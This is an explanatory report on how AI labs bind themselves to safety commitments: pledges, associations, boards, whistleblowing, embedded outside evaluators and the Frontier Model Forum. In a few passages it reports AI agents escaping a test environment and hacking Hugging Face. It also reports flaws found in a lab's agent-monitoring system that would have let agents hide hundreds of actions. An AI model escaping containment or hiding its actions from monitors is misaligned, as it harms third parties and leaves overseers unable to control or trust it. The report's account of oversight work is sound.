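# Membership and obligations in AI labs, consortia and shared safety regimes

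## What it means to join, to sign and to be bound

Companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have joined or signed a growing number of forums, consortia, codes and accords meant to make AI development safer. Some are organizations that admit members, collect fees and hold meetings, while others are only signed documents. The obligations a company takes on vary widely, as do the consequences of breaking them or withdrawing.

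In June 2026 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, expelled a New York firm for excessive trading in customers' accounts, as Perera reported in *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme* (2026). Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a registered broker may deal in most securities only if it belongs to a registered association or trades solely on an exchange of which it is a member. FINRA is the only such association in the country, the law firm Shumaker notes, so an expelled broker generally has to leave the business.

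In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and President Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that ignored it would still own its models and could keep selling them.

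### Five ways of belonging

A member is a company or person that a body admits under its rules of entry, with standing duties such as fees, participation or information sharing. A signatory has put its name to a text, and there may be no body to admit, monitor or expel signatories. Three other arrangements are people belonging to companies, companies binding themselves to one another by contract, and legislatures binding companies by statute, with or without their consent. For a frontier developer (a company that trains frontier models, or "lab" for short), the five arrangements compare roughly as follows.

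| Way of belonging | Who admits | What one owes, and to whom | Who can end it | What ending it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment or board office in a lab | The company hires staff; shareholders or sitting directors usually choose the board | Staff owe work and confidentiality to the employer; directors owe care and loyalty to the company | Either side, within the contract and company law | Pay, perhaps unvested shares, and any say inside the lab |
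| Membership of an association | The association, under its own rules | Fees, participation and whatever else the rules demand, to the association and fellow members | The member by resigning, the association by expelling | The benefits of membership and some reputation; the whole trade where the law makes membership compulsory |
| Signature of a pledge | Nobody, though a host decides whom to invite | Whatever the text promises, to a public that usually cannot enforce it | The signatory alone | Reputation, and possibly a legal claim |
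| Contract between companies | Each party accepts the other | The agreed performance, to the other party | The parties, on the terms they set | Damages, or the loss of what the other side supplied |
| Coverage by statute | Nobody; the law applies to whoever does the thing it covers | Legal duties, to the state and sometimes to people harmed | The legislature, or the company by giving up the activity | The activity itself |

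In practice, one promise often falls under several rows. To keep the White House accord, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company has to assign an internal team to check its controls, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors receive the reports. Carrying out the pledge therefore depends on employment, contract and board office.

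An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or checks its safeguards. It would ordinarily owe its duties to the lab that hired it, since the public is not a party to the contract. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord neither sets technical standards for the audit nor names the auditors. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts the free choice of auditor as a strength because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. That freedom may also be a weakness, because a lab that picks and pays its auditor can usually replace one whose findings it dislikes.

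Staff and directors are often the first to see a breach, and they can lose their jobs for reporting it. The governments that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 2026 promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels but did not settle how the channels would work (Government.nl, 2026).

Membership of an association is the hardest to classify, because it can matter very little or a great deal. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, FINRA usually argues in court that membership is voluntary, so an expelled broker loses little more than a place at a country club. A federal appeals court took another view in 2024. National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) quotes the judges as writing that securities law generally turns FINRA's decision to expel a member into "a flat legal prohibition on trading securities at all". Sidley's *Securities Enforcement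 and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that, under the doctrine the court applied, a private entity may hold governmental authority only if an accountable agency makes the final decision.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds and that writes rules for its members and can discipline them. They are modelling it on FINRA, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies intend to proceed without government oversight. Unless a statute also requires labs to belong, expulsion from the new body would be much closer to expulsion from a country club than to a brokerage's expulsion from FINRA.

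A company cannot free itself from a statute simply by resigning. Even a broker must file a written notice to give up its registration, and under the U.S. Code the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA, can attach terms to the withdrawal. The nearest equivalent for a lab would be to stop training or selling the models that a law covers, or to move the work outside the legislature's jurisdiction.

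### When a promise binds

Most promises in this field are revocable commitments, meaning that the party that made them can withdraw or rewrite them without another party's consent. This is usually true of a lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A commitment is binding if breaking it has legal, financial or reputational consequences that the party that made it cannot cancel alone.

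Legal consequences come from a court or regulator, in the form of damages, a fine, an order to stop or the loss of a licence. They require a rule precise enough to break and someone with the right to complain. Financial costs can arise without either, as when customers cancel, an insurer raises its premium or an executive who leaves early forfeits shares. A lab could also create a financial cost on purpose by giving money to a third party, who would pay it to someone else if the lab broke its promise.

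Reputational damage is the easiest penalty to set up and the least certain to take effect. People have to learn of the breach, agree that it was one, and care for long enough to buy, work or vote differently. Loose wording makes this harder. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) relays an objection from Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, that the White House accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". If a company writes its own definition, critics will struggle to show that it fell short.

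The Cato Institute discusses the suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, could punish a lab for breaking a voluntary pledge because the companies made their promises in public. The argument is plausible, but it probably applies mainly to a company that keeps advertising a promise while breaking it. A company that openly withdrew its promise before changing its conduct would be much harder to accuse of misleading anyone, so on this reading signatories would remain free to end a pledge they had made honestly.

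### Four questions for any regime

Regimes that look alike differ in who belongs, what members owe, what happens to a member that breaches its obligations or leaves, and who can detect a breach and act on it.

A regime's membership limits how much restraint it can deliver, even if every member behaves well, and labs can evidently choose the pledges that suit them. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing. Six weeks later Microsoft signed the Paris declaration, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are missing from its list of companies, and the United States and China from its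 list of governments. Of the seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both 2026 texts.

Members' obligations depend heavily on the verbs in the agreement. In the Paris text, developers "commit" to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to keeping the means to shut them down. They only "acknowledge" a risk relating to the removal of safeguards from models. Support for outside evaluation applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A developer could therefore refuse an evaluator on the grounds that this one was not appropriate, and the declaration names nobody to settle the dispute.

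A member will accept a penalty for breaking the rules only if leaving would be worse. If it loses nothing by resigning, it can do that instead of paying a fine. FINRA can impose quite modest penalties and expect people to accept them, because the alternative is to lose their livelihood. In the New York case it suspended two supervisors from supervisory roles for three months, fined them $5,000 each and required 20 hours of training, according to FX News Group's *FINRA expels Reid & Rudiger, bars cofounders*. It barred the founders from working with any member firm, which shows what people risk if they refuse the smaller sanctions. The Paris declaration has neither a sanction nor an exit clause, so a signatory could abandon it without giving notice.

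The person who can discover a breach rarely has the power to act on it. A regulator may never hear that a lab skipped a test, and an engineer who knows may have no means of penalising the lab. Securities law partly addresses this by requiring the SEC, or a body acting on its direction, to inspect each newly registered broker, normally within six months. Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and National Law Review notes that no federal agency supervises compliance. The auditors, who are best placed to discover a breach, would therefore report it to the company that committed it.

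### Free riders and reluctant rivals

All of this matters more because safety testing takes time and staff, and a lab that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not. A free rider benefits from others' restraint, or from a shared reputation, without sharing the burden. Suppose that most labs hold back a model to test it properly. A lab that skips the tests can sell first and still profit from the public's belief that the industry is careful. It can do this by never joining an agreement, or by signing one and then doing very little. Free riding by a signatory is harder to spot, and it makes the signatures of sincere companies less credible because outsiders cannot tell which companies are sincere.

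Another sort of lab would rather see everyone careful than everyone hurried, and would gladly hold back if its rivals did the same. It has no wish to cheat, but it fears losing customers, staff and investors to competitors if it alone is careful. If it doubts that the others will hold back, it will hurry too, and the whole industry may end up moving faster than any single company wanted.

These two problems need different remedies. A would-be free rider changes course only when defecting leaves it worse off, which requires penalties or benefits that members can withhold. A reluctant rival mainly needs evidence about what other labs are doing, through audits it can trust and early notice when another lab drops a promise. Labs probably have some of both motives, and outsiders can't easily tell which one leads a company to speed up.

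The Tribune reports that the White House accord came after technology executives suggested that the industry slow frontier development, so at least some of them seem to have wanted a restraint that others would share. But the controls the companies agreed to cover monitoring, audit and oversight, and each company still sets its own pace. A contract in which labs bound one another to go slower could be illegal, because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rivals to agree to restrict output or trade.

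### The regimes by date

- September 2016: Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded and that later admitted universities and civil-society groups.
- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.
- July 2023: Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed.
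- September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that the company adopted alone and can rewrite alone.
- February 2024: AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the US standards agency NIST opened to companies, universities and other organisations.
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit and under which they promised to publish safety frameworks.
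- July 2025: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to showing compliance with a binding law.
- September 2025: California's SB 53, a statute that obliges large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.
- September 2026: Standards Authority for Frontier AI, still a plan; OpenAI confirmed work on a joint standards body on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
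- 29 September 2026: White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six companies and the president as signatories.
- 9 November 2026: Paris declaration on AI safety and security, with nine governments and nine companies as signatories.

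## Inside a single lab: staff, boards, outside evaluators and the lab's own policies

Most of these regimes depend on what people do inside one company. If a lab promises to test a model before release, an employee has to run the test, a manager has to take the result seriously, and the directors have to back the manager when the result would delay a product. Employees and directors belong to the lab in the ordinary sense, but since October 2026 a few outside evaluators have had desks and laptops at a lab while working for another organisation.

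### What staff owe, and what they may say

Employees of AI labs normally promise to keep company information confidential during and after their employment. One reason is that a departing researcher could take a valuable training method to a competitor. But the duty can also cover the test results, incident reports and internal messages that an outsider would need to check whether a lab was keeping its commitments.

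In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI expected departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them indefinitely from criticizing the company, even if they relied only on public facts. Staff who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, thought at the time that he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. But the threat could have kept people quiet without ever being carried out. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

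In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with an internal hotline and a statement that staff may report to regulators. That month Anthropic committed in its safety framework not to impose non-disparagement terms that discouraged people from raising safety concerns in public. Either company could rewrite its policy, but whistleblower statutes now protect some disclosures regardless.

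By September 2026, staff were criticising their employers quite openly. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

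The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR was investigating a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied leaking intellectual property.

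Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the press accounts did not identify the information or the group that received it (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). It was also unclear what information was involved when OpenAI fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024 (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, relaying an account by The Information). Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its remaining staff have reason to be wary of outside evaluators, because they do not know what their colleagues did wrong. They are free to say publicly that they think their employer is reckless, but confidentiality stops them from publishing most of the evidence.

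### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Staff answer to managers, and managers answer to a board. In most companies, shareholders elect the board and can replace directors who put caution ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some of the power to choose directors to people who are supposed to serve a goal other than profit.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that the number they elect would grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

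They cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model, but they can choose directors who would, or who would replace a chief executive who refused. This indirect power probably works better against a slow drift away from the company's purpose than against a bad decision made in a hurry.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. The trustees' security therefore depends on how large that majority must be, and the 2023 description did not give the figure.

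Enforcement of the trust is also left to private parties. The trust is a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Lawyers who worked on the design wrote on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum in 2023 that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held a sufficient stake for long enough. A member of the public who thought the trustees had neglected their duties would have no obvious way to bring a claim.

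### OpenAI's nonprofit and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) records an agreement between the state and OpenAI under which the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept control. Delaware issued a separate statement that it did not object.

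Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, gives the most detailed account of the conditions and counts 20 concessions. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop a model's release.

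The committee has used these powers. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He added that its requests for more data had held up other releases and that nobody had pushed back.

Yet most of the nonprofit directors who are meant to oversee the company also sit on its board. When Not For Private Gain wrote in September, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second and had not yet done so. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any staff of its own. These directors could vote against OpenAI's interests, but they would depend on OpenAI for nearly all their information.

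OpenAI's investors cannot change the arrangement by themselves. The nonprofit must approve in writing any change to the corporation's mission and any amendment to the corporation's charter that would weaken the nonprofit's special shares. It must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to such a step or to a change of control. The notice gives the states time to go to court, but it does not give them a veto.

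The attorneys general are the obvious enforcers, and others mostly have to lobby them. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked California to revisit its deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

On 16 November Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office accuses the company of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports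 that the legal grounds are public nuisance and California's unfair competition law. A state could use either against a company that had never signed a memorandum. The state may have chosen these grounds because the mission-only rule is hard to enforce. To show a breach, it would have to prove what directors had in mind when they made a decision, whereas a nuisance claim is mainly about what the company did and the resulting danger.

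The memorandum also provides for regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and the attorney general's office. The meetings evidently did not give Bonta what he wanted. In his complaint, he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was a small research laboratory, and defined AGI in it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as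 an example of a trigger.

It would be hard to show that the condition for OpenAI's promise had been met. Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and OpenAI did not say whose estimate would count or who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious. A company that wanted to keep competing could call the leading project careless, or claim to be in the lead itself, in which case the promise would not apply. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Altman predicted that by the end of that year OpenAI would have something in-house that he regarded as AGI. The rival would also have to accept the help, and competition law might block the two companies' plans.

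The text was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the corporation must publish the charter and adopt it as its principles for carrying out its mission, so OpenAI can no longer quietly delete the promise. Not For Private Gain adds that the company has said little publicly about how it views the obligation today, and calls for it to explain what it has done to prepare.

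The restructuring may even have removed one obstacle to stopping and helping a competitor win, which is that OpenAI's shareholders would presumably lose a great deal of money. Directors of an ordinary company would worry about that loss, but OpenAI's directors would have to disregard it if stopping counted as a safety decision. However, the company has not said publicly which decisions it regards as matters of safety and security, so outsiders can't be sure the rule would apply.

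### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic made a more precise promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous their capabilities were, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models became more capable faster than it could put the safeguards in place, and would wait until it caught up. It might substantially loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling up its models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

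In 2023, Anthropic committed to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy lacked the full definition it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that the current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but Obsolete noted that the more detailed warning-sign tests were still missing. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but not in the main version history.

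Anthropic kept its central promise in the October 2024 revision. According to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, the company would delay releasing a model that came close to certain capabilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, until it had contained the risk.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Except in an extreme emergency, the earlier promise had depended only on a model's danger and the state of Anthropic's safeguards. The new one also depends on Anthropic's position relative to competitors, which the company assesses itself. To replace the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish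 safety roadmaps, which set goals for future work, and regular risk reports, in which it argues that its models are acceptably safe.

Anthropic mainly argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped in 2023, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not acted as it had expected. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is how a company that competes reluctantly would reason, and Anthropic may well be sincere.

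Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would set a lab back. A lab in a close race is the most tempted to cut a test short, and version 3.0 permits a lab in that position to continue. Chris Painter of METR told Time that he found the change understandable but feared that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment raising the alarm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, had warned in Mint's article more than a year earlier that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about staying in the race.

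The critics are right that the new promise is weaker, though Anthropic might not have kept the old one when tested. The company could have rewritten it whenever it became inconvenient, and no outsider could have prevented that. Outsiders can at least examine what the company offered in exchange. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's first risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The reviewers did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the reliability of such answers. Readers learned from the review that the argument was weak, which they could not have learned from a bare promise to pause, but METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

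OpenAI has loosened its commitments in another way. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it promised to stop further development if a model reached a critical level of capability in certain fields. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain reports that this document omits the stopping rule and mostly leaves out models used only inside the company. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaching the second document, which makes its narrower commitments easier to enforce.

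### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

Outside testers used to see little beyond the model. OpenAI gave METR (2026) remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its unedited reasoning for an evaluation in June 2026, along with a setup guide and some written answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators and governments might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control unless they had deeper access.

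On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that labs give independent evaluators access like an employee's, so they could check whether a company followed its own safety practices and report incidents of misbehaviour (CNA, *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). Anthropic committed to doing this, and Altman pledged to match it (Mint).

Anthropic's first arrangement to give outside evaluators employee-level access was in place by 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them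 as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi set out the terms of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They are much narrower than the terms METR has at Anthropic.

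| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, roughly as much as internal risk teams | Its findings, with limited redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Only what Anthropic approves |
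| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Model versions and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
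| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and test results | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's | Some findings, though most of its work is for OpenAI's staff |

As thezvi observes, none of the four assessments at OpenAI is mainly meant to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, although such checks were central to Amodei's proposal. METR had asked for a broader survey of misbehaviour and the chance to analyse internal incidents.

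Assessors at OpenAI also have limited contact with its staff. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must inform the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who had noticed a breach would be unlikely to want management to know about the conversation beforehand, especially after the October dismissals. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

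Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The first point is fair, but the agreements still let assessors see much less than an employee can.

Publication rights have improved in places. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it had removed (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws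 in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Who pays depends on the evaluator. Anthropic will fund the work of Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial dealings with the lab, a condition Accenture seems not to meet. METR is better placed to criticize a lab that hosts it because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026,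 according to METR's *Updates*.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But bank inspectors have state authority, and a bank cannot switch regulators because it dislikes their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can presumably drop them unless a contract prevents it. Several of OpenAI's engagements with evaluators last only weeks or months. An evaluator's main protection is that the public would notice its removal and think less of the lab, but this works only for evaluators people have heard of.

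Outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. METR published reviews of two parts of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, and SecureBio is reviewing another part. Faculty's engagement was still at an early stage in October. OpenAI's four assessors had only just signed their agreements in mid-November, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer follow-up in early 2027.

The two labs have also been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for safety problems, Mint reports, citing The Information. Unlike Altman's pledge, a signed contract would give each company a legal claim if the other backed out early. But the tests would not cover experimental models, such as those running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

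## The Frontier Model Forum

Two labs can test each other's models by contract, but a larger group that wants to exchange warnings regularly needs more organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an association called the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly for that purpose. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still the only members in June 2026, as the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026).

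The Forum also tries to identify good safety practices and support research. It focuses on severe risks to public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two signatories of the White House accord, xAI and Nvidia, are not members.

### Who can join

The fullest version of the entry rules that the Forum has published is the 2024 text of the Forum's *Membership* page. An applicant must:

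- prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, and that the reviews may lead it to delay or suspend deployment;
- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society;
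- commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the same criteria more briefly, under the headings capability, safety record and intention to contribute. It leaves out the three-year minimum, so the Forum may have changed that term since 2024.

Most of the safety requirements concern what a company has in place and set no standard for how well it works. A lab has to show that a review could delay a model, but it doesn't have to say which test result would cause a delay. Anthropic could probably meet this requirement even without its old promise to pause, because its reviews can still delay a release. The requirement covers only deployment, so a lab could meet it without any means of stopping a training run.

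The requirement on outside research is similarly loose. A company must show that it supports third-party evaluations, which it might do by paying for studies of AI in general. The published text does not require it to let outsiders test its models.

### The twelve-month test

Whether a company can prove its capability depends on what counts as a frontier model. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute.

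The Forum does not publish a pass mark. The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. It can illustrate how the test might work, although the index is not the Forum's own measure.

Suppose a company applied on 3 September 2026. Its model would be compared with those in wide use since 3 September 2025 or earlier. The best of these on Epoch's index was GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, with a score of 150, so the applicant's model would need to score higher than that. OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch also found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an applicant could be roughly a year behind the leader and still pass.

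xAI is the most obvious non-member that might qualify. It claims that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released well after GPT-5, as 9to5Mac reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), using another name for the company. If the claim is even roughly right, xAI would pass comfortably.

Some Chinese developers might also pass, though the evidence is less direct. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its best model scored 46.3 on a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. These scores can't be converted exactly into Epoch's, but the gap does not look large enough to rule the companies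 out.

Besides being capable enough, these companies would have to meet the safety criteria and want to join. But the example suggests the capability test isn't what keeps the Forum at six members. A company may not need to train a frontier model, because the criteria also admit those that deploy one at scale. A cloud provider could presumably qualify by selling access to another company's model.

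The pass mark rises every year as newer models reach their first anniversary. By September 2027, the score to beat would be GPT-6 Astra's 167, or higher if a better model had come into wide use in the meantime. The published criteria cover admission but include no later test, so a member whose models fell behind could probably stay.

### Who runs it and who pays

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a US tax category that covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such an organisation promotes the common interests of its members, whereas a charity has to serve the public. The Forum describes its work as a public benefit and has a policy against lobbying.

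The Forum's members oversee it directly. Each voting member may appoint one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which is available on Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of American nonprofits. The return lists four of the five voting directors as independent, but on this form the word mainly means that the Forum does not pay them, so they may still work for a lab.

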